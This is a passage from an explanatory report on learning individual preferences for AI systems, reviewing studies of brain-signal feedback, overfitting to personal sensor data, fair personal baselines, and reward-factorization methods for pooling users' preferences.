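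The experiment is weaker evidence about preferences because nobody watched the simulated arm. The system instead replayed EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier study. It must therefore have used some rule to choose which simulated moves called for an error response, but Kim and colleagues don't describe it. The 12 people had never seen the simulated obstacles, although the paper presents the arm as learning an unspoken preference for keeping clear of them. Replay did make training more practical, because an observer would have had to watch for 83 hours to provide a separate two-second recording for each of the 150,000 steps.

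Kim's December 2025 master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the same experiment with the same figures, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Noticing an error and valuing an outcome

People can notice an error without caring about the outcome. In the maze, the observers knew where the program was supposed to go, so they could recognise a wrong turn whether or not they wanted the program to get there.

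If Ruth's assistant puts her brother through at 11 p.m., her brain may produce an error response because the assistant broke her rule, even if she is glad to hear from him. If the assistant lets unwanted calls through every night, she may come to expect them, and her error response may weaken. A reward of 1 − p could then be higher for the unwanted calls than for the welcome one.

Xu and colleagues' classifier detected 77% of errors in which the program moved to the wrong square and 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed put. They suggest that some errors matter more to people than others. A simpler explanation is that a wrong move is easier to see than a failure to move. If so, training on this signal alone would favour mistakes of inaction and any others the observer is likely to miss.

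Combining EEG with other signals doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Towards personalized human AI interaction*, Shih, Jangraw and colleagues (2017) tried to make a simulated self-driving car slow down near things that interested its passenger. They used data from an earlier experiment in which people looked at objects while travelling through virtual streets. For each person, a classifier combined EEG, pupil size and the time spent looking at each object to estimate whether it was interesting. Image software then extended these labels to similar objects that the person hadn't seen.

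The car learned to follow another vehicle at a safe distance. It also gained 3 points when an object labelled interesting was in view and lost 1 point when one labelled uninteresting was. For eight of the ten people, it learned to keep the interesting objects in view about 20% longer than the uninteresting ones.

For the other two participants, the system labelled nearly every object as interesting. For one of them, it labelled 98% of the interesting objects correctly but 95% of the uninteresting ones wrongly. The average reward was therefore about 2.9 near an interesting object and 2.8 near an uninteresting one, which gave the car almost no incentive to treat them differently. For one of the successful participants, these averages were 2.3 and −0.95.

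However, "interesting" here meant belonging to a category the experimenters had told people to count. Someone who disliked grand pianos could have counted them as carefully as someone who loved them, so a car trained on those signals would have slowed down at every piano for both passengers.

### Signals of value

Some brain activity is more closely related to value. According to Donoso's review of the imaging research, the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, responds to expected rewards. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracks the value of different kinds of goods, possibly on a common scale. Activity in the closely related orbitofrontal cortex reflects how much people are willing to pay.

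Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, tested whether brain activity could predict choices that people hadn't yet made. They recorded brain responses to items from people who weren't making decisions, and fitted models relating those responses to choices. The models predicted choices involving new items and choices by new groups of people accurately enough to show that the approach is feasible. This is better evidence about preferences than an error response is, because the items differed in how much people wanted them. But the models predict choices, and a choice can still come from habit or a lapse of self-control.

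Activity in a brain region linked to value doesn't prove that a person values something, because the same region can respond for other reasons. For example, the ventral striatum is also involved in seeking novelty. Suppose a region is active for 80% of the things Ruth wants and 40% of the things she doesn't, and that she wants half of what she sees. When the region is active, the probability that she wants the item is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. This is useful evidence, but an assistant that acted on every such response would be wrong a third of the time.

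The regions with the clearest links to value are hard to measure at home. Most are deep in the brain or on the underside of the frontal lobes, where fMRI can record them but an EEG headset gets little or no direct signal. Donoso hopes software will learn to predict fMRI activity from EEG. That might help, but each prediction would add its own errors to those of the value decoder.

### Differences between brains

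A decoder that works for one person may fail for another. Error-related potentials seem to carry over fairly well between people, judging by a study in which Kim and colleagues trained each decoder on eleven people and tested it on the twelfth. For a few people, though, the decoder did barely better than chance.

Blood-flow signals have needed more adjustment. In Santaniello, Russell and colleagues' *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), 25 people wore an fNIRS headband while they watched or controlled a robot arm and two video games. Classifiers estimated from the signals how well the task was going. Their average F1 score was 67% with two levels of performance and 46% with three, compared with about 50% and 33% for guessing between equally common answers. When the researchers took a model trained on other people and adjusted it using a small amount of a new person's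 data, the average score rose by 17% with two levels and 41% with three.

A follow-up paper, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), found that such signals could improve a simulated robot's learning. The robot learned from recorded data, so people wouldn't need to wear the headband throughout its training.

Concepts also differ between brains. In *Unique Semantic Space in the Brain of Each Beholder Predicts Perceived Similarity* (2014), Charest, Kievit and colleagues scanned people on two days as they looked at pictures of objects, some of them personally meaningful. The researchers measured how similar the brain activity was for each pair of objects. The pattern of similarities was stable over the two days and unique to each person. For the meaningful objects, it also predicted how a person's judgements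 of similarity would differ from other people's.

An assistant decoding what "a quiet evening" meant to Ruth would therefore need some of her own data. A shared error response requires less calibration but contains much less information about her.

### Judging what a model produces

No published study seems to have tested whether brain signals can predict which of two written chatbot answers a person prefers. In the closest experiment, *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from ten people as each judged 130 AI-generated images against the prompts that had produced them. After seeing each image, the person pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied.

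The best classifier predicted the answer with 80.7% accuracy from two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the button press. The classes were balanced, so guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy was highest with signals from one to two seconds before the press, and it fell most when the researchers left out the electrodes at the front of the head. Both results suggest that the classifier detected a judgement and not just preparation to move a finger.

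The researchers excluded images that people rated differently when asked again. This gave the classifier cleaner examples but removed the cases where people were unsure and another source of evidence would be most useful. Many prompts also had objectively right answers, such as a picture of seven ice cubes and three coins, so a person could be dissatisfied with an image because it showed the wrong number of objects, not because of a personal preference.

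Zhang and colleagues then used the classifier to decide when to generate another image. If it estimated less than a 50% chance that the person was satisfied, a language model compared the image with the original request and rewrote the prompt for another attempt, up to five times. In tests with five people, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% at the first attempt to 92% at the end for GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3% to 28% for Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator.

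These gains may owe little to the EEG, which only determined whether the language model made another attempt, not what it changed. Repeated corrections by a capable language model could also produce the steady improvement over five rounds that Zhang and colleagues cite as evidence that the brain signal was guiding the process. They compared the results only with the first image. To isolate the EEG's contribution, they would need to compare their loop with one that always made five attempts, or one that asked the person to press a button.

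The method could help people who can't speak or press a button, which is the researchers' main purpose. But their participants were healthy adults with an average age of 21.5, and the classifier learned from their button presses. Zhang and colleagues say that performance is still limited without calibration to the individual, so calibration would be hardest for a person who has never been able to give clear ratings.

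Timing is a further problem with written answers. A picture appears all at once, but a reader may spend a minute on an answer, agreeing with one sentence and objecting to the next. Donoso suggests using eye tracking to match each brain response to the words that caused it. EEG is fast enough for this, but fMRI responses to neighbouring words overlap.

### Proposals to train AI on brain data

Donoso, who works at the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, proposed *reinforcement learning from human brain* in January 2026. It would add recordings of raters' brains to the usual training on human feedback. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity that training tries to increase would be the average of:

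r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r is the ordinary reward learned from ratings, and B is a signal from brain regions involved in value. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, where π and π₀ are the probabilities of the answer under the current and starting models. The numbers α and β weight the brain signal and the penalty. Nobody could scan a person for every answer produced in training, but another model could learn from earlier recordings to predict B.

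In the earlier example, raters' answers gave a reward of 1.2 for holding Ruth's call and 0.4 for putting it through. Suppose the brain signals were −0.5 for holding it and 0.9 for putting it through. Leaving out the penalty, the scores would be 1.2 − 0.5α and 0.4 + 0.9α. Training would favour holding the call if α were below 0.57 and putting it through if it were above that. Neither the ratings nor the recordings can determine α, because choosing it means deciding which to trust when they disagree.

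Donoso also suggests using signals of confidence to give less weight to ratings that people are unsure about. This seems more promising in the short term, because it doesn't require a brain signal to overrule what a person says. But a rater could just report how sure they are, so researchers would have to show that the EEG added something.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't test these methods. The methods would also mainly improve a population model, since the recordings would come from raters. Ruth's assistant would learn more about what raters value, but not necessarily anything about Ruth.

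*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys a wider set of ways to use neuroscience to make AI safer. One is to fine-tune AI systems on brain data so that their internal representations become more like people's, in the hope that they learn from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar situations. Another is to infer the brain's own reward functions, partly with inverse reinforcement learning, which would face the problem of separating what people want from how they decide. The paper describes many of these proposals as embryonic.

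Some evidence suggests that brain data can improve AI models in other ways, though it doesn't show that the models learned anyone's preferences. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes speech models that became better at representing meaning after training on fMRI responses to stories. In another study it reviews, researchers adjusted language models using patterns shared with human brain activity, and the models' accuracy on reasoning tasks rose by up to 13 percentage points.

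### Values that behaviour omits

Donoso mainly argues that actions contain only part of the information in the brain. A record of Ruth's phone use shows that she scrolled at midnight, but her brain activity might also reveal that she hesitated, considered going to bed and had to make an effort to put the phone down even briefly. A system trained only on her taps would never receive this information, some of which would be directly relevant to whether she wanted to scroll or lacked control.

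This argument is plausible, but a recording captures only a small, noisy part of what happens in the brain. Researchers also have to interpret the recorded patterns, usually by comparing them with something a person did or said, or with a task whose right answer they already know. The decoders in these experiments learned from the following labels.

| Study | What the decoder learned to predict |
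|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Whether a move was right or wrong in a game |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether a robot had made an error |
| Shih and colleagues | Whether an object was in the category people had to count |
| Santaniello and colleagues | How well an agent was performing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether people said they were satisfied |

Only the last of these is a direct report of what someone liked. A decoder trained on such reports, or on choices, can reproduce their errors. If Ruth occasionally presses the wrong button, her mistakes will tend to cancel out over many examples, and the decoder may become more accurate than her individual ratings. But if she regularly gives high ratings out of politeness, the decoder will learn to classify those answers as satisfying. The usual accuracy test won't detect this bias, because it compares the decoder's output with the same kind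 of rating.

Mineault and colleagues recommend imitating selected abilities of the brain rather than copying all of it, because people's brains produce prejudice and poor judgement as well as kindness. Brain data alone can't be used to choose these abilities, since a person can find both cruelty and kindness rewarding.

One possible answer is to train the decoder when a person's choices are relatively trustworthy and use it when they aren't. Ruth could choose between activities on a quiet Sunday afternoon, and the decoder could learn how her brain responds to the ones she prefers. It could then estimate how much she values scrolling at midnight. But this assumes that an activity means the same thing to her at both times. Donoso cites research showing that self-control changes the value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so the decoder might only show that she values scrolling more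 at midnight, not whether to follow her midnight preferences or her afternoon ones.

A better test would focus on cases where the decoder disagrees with the person's own rating. If Ruth rated an evening's scrolling highly but the decoder indicated that she hadn't valued it, researchers could ask her a week later, after she had slept well and looked back over the evening, which assessment she agreed with. If she sided with the decoder more often than chance would explain, and more often than she sided with a second rating taken the next morning, the recording would have provided information that asking her hadn't.

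## Overfitting to one person's history

An EEG headset produces millions of numbers in an evening, but they cover only that evening. Watches and phones have the same limitation. A watch that reads Ruth's pulse once a second collects 7.8 million readings in 90 days, and a flexible model can find patterns in them that are accidents of those 90 days. Fitting such accidents is called *overfitting*, and it makes the model's predictions fail on new data.

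### Millions of readings, sixteen days

Readings taken close together largely repeat each other. If Ruth sleeps badly on Monday because her father is ill, she will probably sleep badly on Tuesday for the same reason, so Tuesday adds less than a full day's information. Suppose each day has a correlation of r with the next, and the correlation fades steadily, to r² after two days and r³ after three. For estimating an average, n such days are worth about this many independent ones:

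n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

This number is the *effective sample size*. With 90 days and a correlation of 0.7, it is 90 × 0.3 / 1.7, or about 16. If Ruth's sleep has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, we can estimate her average only to within about 15 minutes, compared with about 6 if the 90 nights were independent.

Measuring more often hardly helps. If the correlation fades at the same rate within each day, hourly readings have a correlation of 0.985 with their neighbours, and by the formula all 2,160 of them are again equivalent to only 16 independent readings. The same is true of the 7.8 million readings taken every second. The extra readings can average out sensor errors and show what happened during a day, but they don't extend the period that Ruth's records cover.

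Each additional feature gives a model another way to fit the data by chance. In *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) trained models on 130 features and sometimes only 60 days of data. With more features than days, an ordinary linear model can usually reproduce any list of daily ratings exactly, even a random one. The researchers penalised large weights to reduce this danger, but they still name overfitting as a risk. Testing features one at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Among 130 irrelevant features, six or seven will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and more will pass if the test treats correlated days as independent.

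The decisions that matter most may also be rare. In 90 days Ruth might unlock her phone thousands of times but get only three calls from the hospital, the ones she would least want to miss. Some situations, such as a holiday or an illness of her own, won't appear at all. Gaps in the data aren't random, because people may stop wearing a watch or answering surveys when they feel worst. They can also be large. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, 2026) began with 8,218 data points from students' phones and had 2,786 left after removing days with poor coverage, extreme values and a period of server trouble.

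### How test data leaks into training

Researchers check for overfitting by holding back some data and testing the model on it. The check works only if the held-back data differs from the training data as much as future data will.

Much of the evidence on this comes from research on mood, because people can report their mood several times a day. In *Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities* (2019), Bautista-Salinas, Roca González and colleagues tried to predict the moods of four people aged 55 to 67 from wristband data. Each person gave only 42 to 64 mood reports. The researchers assumed that a report held for the surrounding hour and split that hour into one-minute pieces, so one report could become more than 60 labelled examples, each with 203 features.

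When Bautista-Salinas and colleagues split the pieces of data at random, parts of the same hour ended up in both the training and the test data, and the best personal model was 90% accurate. When they held out a whole day instead, accuracy fell below 40%, which is not much better than guessing among the three or four moods each model could predict. They explain that the test day was completely new to the model, but any day on which someone used the model would also be new to it.

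Random splits also make results depend on luck. When Ahmed and colleagues repeated their split 50 times in the experiment on regretted scrolling, they found that their earlier single split had underestimated the performance of all three models and exaggerated the differences between them.

A model intended for new people can also fail by recognising the people it trained on. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give the example of diagnosing Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If recordings of all four people appear in both the training and test data, a model can be 100% accurate by learning rules that identify the person, such as that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second is healthy, without learning anything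 useful about the disease.

They demonstrated the effect on phone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, walking, climbing or descending stairs, and lying down. When they split the records at random into training and test sets, the error was about 2%, however many people they included. When they tested on people the model hadn't seen, the error was 27% with data from two people and fell to about 7% with the most training data. They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearables for medical predictions and found that 28 had split by record. The median error was 5.6% in those papers and 13% in the papers that split by person. The papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. The phone experiment doesn't have this limitation, because it tested both kinds of split on the same data.

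A personal model has to learn its user's patterns, so it should be tested on that user rather than on people left out of training. Saeb and colleagues recommend training on a person's earlier records and testing on later ones. Even with this split, the last training day resembles the first test day, so *TrustmeWatcher* (2026), which predicts workers' well-being from their activity, leaves out one full day at each boundary. The LongNAP experiments on phone use left out a week.

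### Eighty per cent accuracy that adds nothing

A model can do well on a properly designed train-test split and still have learned only what each person usually wants. Suppose an assistant predicts whether Ruth and Daniel want a late call put through, and each of them tells it the right answer on 100 nights. Ruth wants the call held on 80 nights, and Daniel wants it put through on 80.

| Method | Ruth's nights right | Daniel's nights right | Accuracy |
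|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold, for everyone | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| Each person's usual answer | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| A model using phone and watch data | 80 | 80 | 80% |

A note reading "Ruth: hold, Daniel: put through" does just as well as the model, which looks 30 points better than guessing. If the model always predicts the usual answer, it is wrong on all 40 unusual nights, the only nights on which the assistant needed the data.

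The improvement over this personal baseline is zero here. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, call this improvement *user lift*. They looked for it in two public datasets, one of students and one of people connected with a university and their families, by using phone location to predict whether each person was stressed or happy on a given day.

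| Prediction | Error when guessing the person's usual state | Error of the personal model |
|---|---|---|
| Students' stress | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Families' happiness | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Families' stress | 25.2% | 23.4% |

None of the models was significantly better than the guess. When DeMasi and colleagues predicted the level of stress or happiness instead, all three models did slightly worse than the person's average. The researchers held out only one day at a time, so the models could learn from the days on either side, but they still weren't reliably better than the baseline. The baseline also had a smaller advantage, because it included the day being tested.

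DeMasi and colleagues reviewed similar research and found that about 77% of studies didn't report a personal baseline. *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* (2016) did, comparing its models with each person's average mood and with a forecast based on the previous two days. According to DeMasi and colleagues, its models were no better than a naive one.

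User lift can understate a model's usefulness when it counts every error equally. A model that caught 10 of Ruth's 20 unusual nights and misjudged 10 ordinary ones would also score 80%, with a lift of zero. It could still be useful if a missed call from the hospital does more harm than an unwanted ring. Researchers should therefore weight errors by how much they harm the person, for both the model and the baseline.

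### How personal models do against a fair baseline

The choice of baseline changes how impressive a result looks. On a scale from 0 to 6, *TrustmeWatcher* had an average squared error of 0.78, which is 40% below the 1.3 from predicting the average across all people, but only 8% below the 0.85 from predicting each person's own average.

Phanord and colleagues followed 24 students for up to a year. A model given only the student's identity explained 17% to 50% of the variation in five daily ratings, including stress and happiness. With data on sleep, movement and phone use added, the range was 18% to 49%. Models trained on one student each seemed to do better, at 22% to 54%, but this score pooled all the students' predictions, so it gave credit for differences between students, such as some being generally happier than others. When scored separately on each portion of test data, the individual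 models did worse than predicting the average.

A larger study found a small benefit. In *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026) asked 133 people about their feelings five times a day for two weeks and tested the models on each person's last four reports. Each person's average explained 40% of the variation in negative feelings and 36% in positive ones. Phone data without the person's identity or history explained only 5% and 11%.

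Combining identity, past feelings and phone data reduced the average error for negative feelings from 0.66 to 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, but made no significant difference for positive feelings. The small gain is probably slightly overstated, because Zhu and colleagues tried several versions and reported the one that did best on the test data. They also didn't run the same model without phone data, so the gain may partly come from better use of past feelings.

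Longer records may help some people. Schreynemackers and colleagues had up to a year of daily ratings from 15 people with recurrent depression, 11 of whom had enough data for a model. When trained on earlier days and tested on later ones, linear models predicted better than the person's own average for eight people. More flexible models also did so for eight, seven of whom were the same. The reductions in error ranged from 0.05 to 1.23 points on a 20-point scale, so some were too small to matter. No model met the accuracy standard that the researchers had set in advance, and they replaced it with a test of whether the model beat the average at all. That test treats up to 50 test periods per person as separate evidence, but the periods come from at most one year and must overlap, so the smallest gains are less certain than they look.

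These results suggest that a few weeks of phone data usually add little if you already know the person's average mood, but that a year of data adds something for some people. Preferences may be harder to learn than moods, because few people state what they want five times a day, as they might report their moods in a study.

### Why a larger group may not help

Adding other people's records would provide more data, but a relation that holds across people may not hold within any one of them. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) illustrates this with typing. Faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they are more experienced, but any one typist makes more mistakes when they speed up. Advising a typist to go faster, based on the group result, would therefore lead them to make more mistakes.

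Group and individual results match when a process is *ergodic*, which requires that everyone follows the same pattern and that the pattern stays stable over time. Fisher and colleagues tested whether the results matched in six datasets of repeated mood reports or heart recordings. They calculated each correlation both across people on a single occasion and across occasions for a single person. The table shows three results from 78 people, some with anxiety or depression, who answered surveys four times a day for 30 days.

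| Pair of feelings or behaviours | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within one person | Spread between individuals (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Low mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoiding activities | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

*Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (2023) points out that some people had no correlation between fear and avoidance, and a few had a negative one, meaning they avoided activities less when they were more afraid. A model of the average person would misjudge those few no matter how many people it had learned from.

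Average levels, however, agreed for 14 of the 15 measures, and average correlations were also close in some of the other datasets. Fisher and colleagues emphasise that correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between group samples. This ratio exaggerates the problem, because their group samples contained largely the same people on different occasions and so were bound to be similar. But chance alone doesn't explain the spread between individuals. With about 130 reports per person, it would give the correlations a standard deviation of only about 0.07 or 0.08, and the standard deviation remained above 0.2 after the researchers removed the correlation between successive reports.

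The main argument for individual models, despite their small samples, is that a pattern across the population may not hold for a particular person. Most people who use their phones after midnight may be night owls who enjoy it, but Ruth may do so mainly after bad news from the hospital. Logs from a million other people would allow a very precise estimate of the general pattern but provide no evidence of Ruth's, while 16 days of her own records would at least be about her. Pooling her data with other people's can make the estimate for her more stable, but only if the model allows her to differ from them.

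### Forgetting too fast or too slowly

Ruth also changes. Before her father's illness, using her phone at midnight probably meant she was scrolling, but now it may mean she is waiting for news. Schreynemackers and colleagues warn that routines, treatment, seasons and life events can change what the same sensor reading means. One of their participants changed so much that the average from the training period became a very poor guide to later months. This person's model had the largest gain over the average, 1.23 points, but some of that may reflect how outdated the average was, and a more recent one would have been harder to beat.

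The usual remedy is to give old data less weight, but this also shrinks the sample. Suppose Ruth answers 80% of late calls until she starts a new job with early mornings, and 20% afterwards. The assistant estimates her rate from a fixed number of recent nights, with one call a night. The table's figures assume the nights are independent, so the real errors would be larger.

| Nights in the average | Typical error before the change | Estimate two weeks after the change (true rate 20%) |
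|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 points | 20% |
| 30 | 7 points | 52% |
| 90 | 4 points | 71% |

With seven nights of data, the assistant adapts within a week but would mistake an unusual week for a new preference. With 90 nights, two weeks after Ruth has stopped wanting calls, it still puts most of them through. No single setting suits every kind of data. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* (2024) compared simple forecasts in seven sets of health-app data. The person's latest report was the best predictor in four sets, and the average of all their past reports was best in the other three.

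Complex models make this choice harder because they need longer records. Bautista-Salinas and colleagues cite earlier research that needed 40 to 60 days of data to predict happiness with over 80% accuracy. A person who changes jobs on day 30 may never provide 60 days of data from the same routine. Short tests can't reveal this problem. Zhu and colleagues tested their models on data from roughly the day after training ended, and say it is unclear how well the models would work weeks or months later.

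A record's age is also a crude guide to whether it still applies. Ruth is a teacher, so her records from last September may predict this September better than those from August. An assistant could instead give more weight to days that resemble today, but it would have to know which resemblances matter, and a phone log may not show that term has started or that someone is in hospital. Keeping old records at a low weight is safer than deleting them. If Ruth's father recovers and comes home, the records from before his illness may again be the best evidence of how she likes to spend her evenings.

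## Using other people's data to learn about one person

A month of records gives only a rough estimate of what Ruth wants, but an assistant with many users also has their records. *Pooling* means using other people's data to make an estimate about one person more stable. It can make up for a short record if the system gives the other people's data the right weight.

### How far to trust one person's record

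Suppose people rate each late call from 0 to 10 by how glad they were to get it. In this invented example, the average across all users is 5. Individuals' long-run averages have a standard deviation of t = 0.5, and each person's ratings vary from call to call with a standard deviation of s = 2. Ruth's ratings of six calls average 7. She may like late calls more than most people do, or she may just have had six good ones.

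The best compromise gives her own average a weight of w and everyone's average a weight of 1 − w, where n is the number of her ratings:

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

With six ratings, w is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.67), or 0.27, and the estimate for Ruth is 5.5. With 50 ratings and the same average, w would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.08), or 0.76, and the estimate would be 6.5. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls individual estimates towards the group's average.

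| Ratings per person | Typical error using everyone's average | Typical error using the person's own average | Typical error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Until people have given 16 ratings each, the average across everyone is a better guide to a typical person than that person's own average. The formula assumes that ratings are independent. Fifty ratings from consecutive days, each with a correlation of 0.7 with the next, would carry only about as much information as nine independent ratings, and w would fall to 0.36.

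Shrinkage reduces the error on average, but it makes the estimates worse for unusual people. If individuals' true averages follow a bell curve, about 3% of people are more than 1.08 points from the middle. With six ratings each, these people would get more accurate estimates if the system used only their own ratings. Someone whose true average is 6.5 would typically get an estimate of 5.4.

### From an average to a reward function

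An average rating is a single number, whereas a reward function has to score any response to any request. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, extend pooling to this case with a method called PReF. They assume that people judge responses by the same few qualities and differ only in how much each quality matters to them. Person i's reward for response y to request x is then:

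r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

The φs are *base reward functions* shared by everyone, and the λs are the person's weights. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability of each choice, as in a population model.

Suppose there are two base functions, one for conciseness and one for warmth. Ruth's weights are 2 and −0.5, and Daniel's are 0.5 and 2.

| Response | Conciseness | Warmth | Reward for Ruth | Reward for Daniel |
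|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.95 |

The model predicts that Ruth will choose A 85% of the time and Daniel 26% of the time. A population model would have to give each response a single score, but this model can capture the disagreement with two numbers per person.

A neural network reads a request and a response and produces J scores, without anyone having to specify qualities such as conciseness or warmth in advance. Training adjusts the network and each person's weights together until the predictions match people's recorded choices. Because the scores and weights are multiplied together, training from a random start is unstable. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore find starting values from a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses, using singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a table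 with a few patterns. Training then refines these values, with a penalty on large weights.

The choices don't uniquely determine the base functions. Doubling one function and halving everybody's weight on it changes no prediction, and neither does mixing two functions and adjusting the weights to match. Labels such as "informal versus formal" are therefore interpretations of the functions. The researchers got these labels by showing GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

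For a new user, the system keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only that person's weights. After each answer, it finds the combination of weights that is still most uncertain and generates two responses that differ mainly in that respect. If Ruth's answers show how much she values conciseness but not how much she values warmth, it shows her two equally concise responses, one warm and one cool. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

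A separate reward model for each person needed about 25 times as much data from that person to match PReF. But language models simulated most of the users in these tests. Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a version rewritten for them, and they preferred the rewritten version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

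That is impressive after 15 questions, especially because the base functions came entirely from simulated users. But the test doesn't isolate the benefit of personalisation, because rewriting the answers to suit the average volunteer might also have beaten the default.

### Whether the gains hold up

Several teams have built similar models, and their results conflict. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) require each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one, so a quality that some people like and others dislike needs two base functions, one to reward it and one to penalise it. They tested LoRe on PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. With about four examples from each new person, LoRe predicted their choices ten percentage points more accurately than a single model for everyone.

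In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) later ran LoRe on PRISM and found it slightly worse for newcomers than a single model. They retrained all of a small language model, whereas Bose and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a ready-made reward model. The two results could therefore both be correct, but LoRe can't be relied on for a gain that depends this much on the underlying model.

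PReF was also less accurate for new users. When Lee and colleagues tested it on simulated users with very diverse tastes, it was 94.4% accurate for the users it had trained on but only 81.1% accurate for new ones. A single model for everyone was 90.5% accurate for the new users. One possible reason is that PReF's penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, which represents a person with no preferences, rather than towards an average person's weights.

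Lee and colleagues' method, VRF, represents each person's preferences as a range of possibilities. It estimates a position in this range from each comparison, gives more weight to more certain estimates, and narrows the range as the person makes more comparisons. VRF also makes less confident predictions when the base functions that matter to a person disagree about a pair of responses. It divides the predicted reward gap by √(1 + πv/8), where v measures the disagreement. For a gap of 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers the higher-reward response is 88% when v is 0 and 73% when v is 8.

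VRF was only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a single model for PRISM's newcomers. Its confidence was much more reliable on PRISM, differing from its accuracy by an average of 2.7 points compared with 8.4 for the single model, but was slightly less reliable in one other test. A reliable probability may be more useful than the small gain in accuracy to an assistant deciding whether to interrupt somebody.

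*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) uses words instead of fixed base functions. Its model reads a few of a person's past choices, writes a description of what the person probably wants from the current request, and turns that description into weighted criteria for scoring the responses. The criteria can change with the request. For one user, responses earned points for creativity and variety when the request was for music recommendations, but for philosophical engagement instead when it was about moral responsibility.

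| Method and test | Accuracy with personalisation | Accuracy of one model for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe on PRISM, original test | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| LoRe on PRISM, tested by Lee and colleagues | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| VRF on PRISM | 61.6% | 60.2% |
| P-GenRM on a filtered version of PRISM | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM on filtered data from Chatbot Arena | 72.7% | 67.2% |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The last two rows use data filtered to difficult cases where personalisation was likely to help, so the gains on ordinary requests may be smaller.

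P-GenRM needs about three examples from each person. On the Chatbot Arena data, its accuracy was 59.8% with one example, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two examples, it did worse than the single model, which scored 67.2%. A method that applied shrinkage properly would have stayed close to the single model when it had only one example, and moved away from it as it got more evidence about the person.

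Zhang and colleagues also sorted users into 50 groups and combined scorings based on the person's own history with scorings based on the histories of similar users. Sixteen scorings from the person's own history gave an accuracy of 73.9%, and adding eight from similar users raised it to 75.9%. Doubling the person's own scorings to 32 instead gave 75.6%. Eight scorings from similar users alone gave 66.9%.

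### How many people, and how different

Developers can collect more answers from the same people or recruit more people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analyse this choice for a model much like PReF. They prove an upper limit on how far a model's performance on its raters can differ from its performance on the whole population. For m raters who give n answers each, the main part of this limit depends on:

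(W/n + B) / m

W is how much the model's errors vary within one rater's answers, and B is how much they vary between raters. Extra answers from the same raters reduce only W/n, so B/m remains however many answers they give. For a fixed total number of answers, the limit is lowest when every answer comes from a different person. But developers need several answers from at least some people, because one answer per person can't show which tastes go together.

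Barreto and colleagues tested their model on artificial raters who liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Given ten examples from each new rater, it predicted their choices correctly about 70% of the time. The researchers also trained a model without recording who gave each answer, then adapted its last layer to each new rater, but it did no better than a single model for everyone. Many standard preference datasets don't record who gave each answer, so developers can't simply reuse them to learn how people differ.

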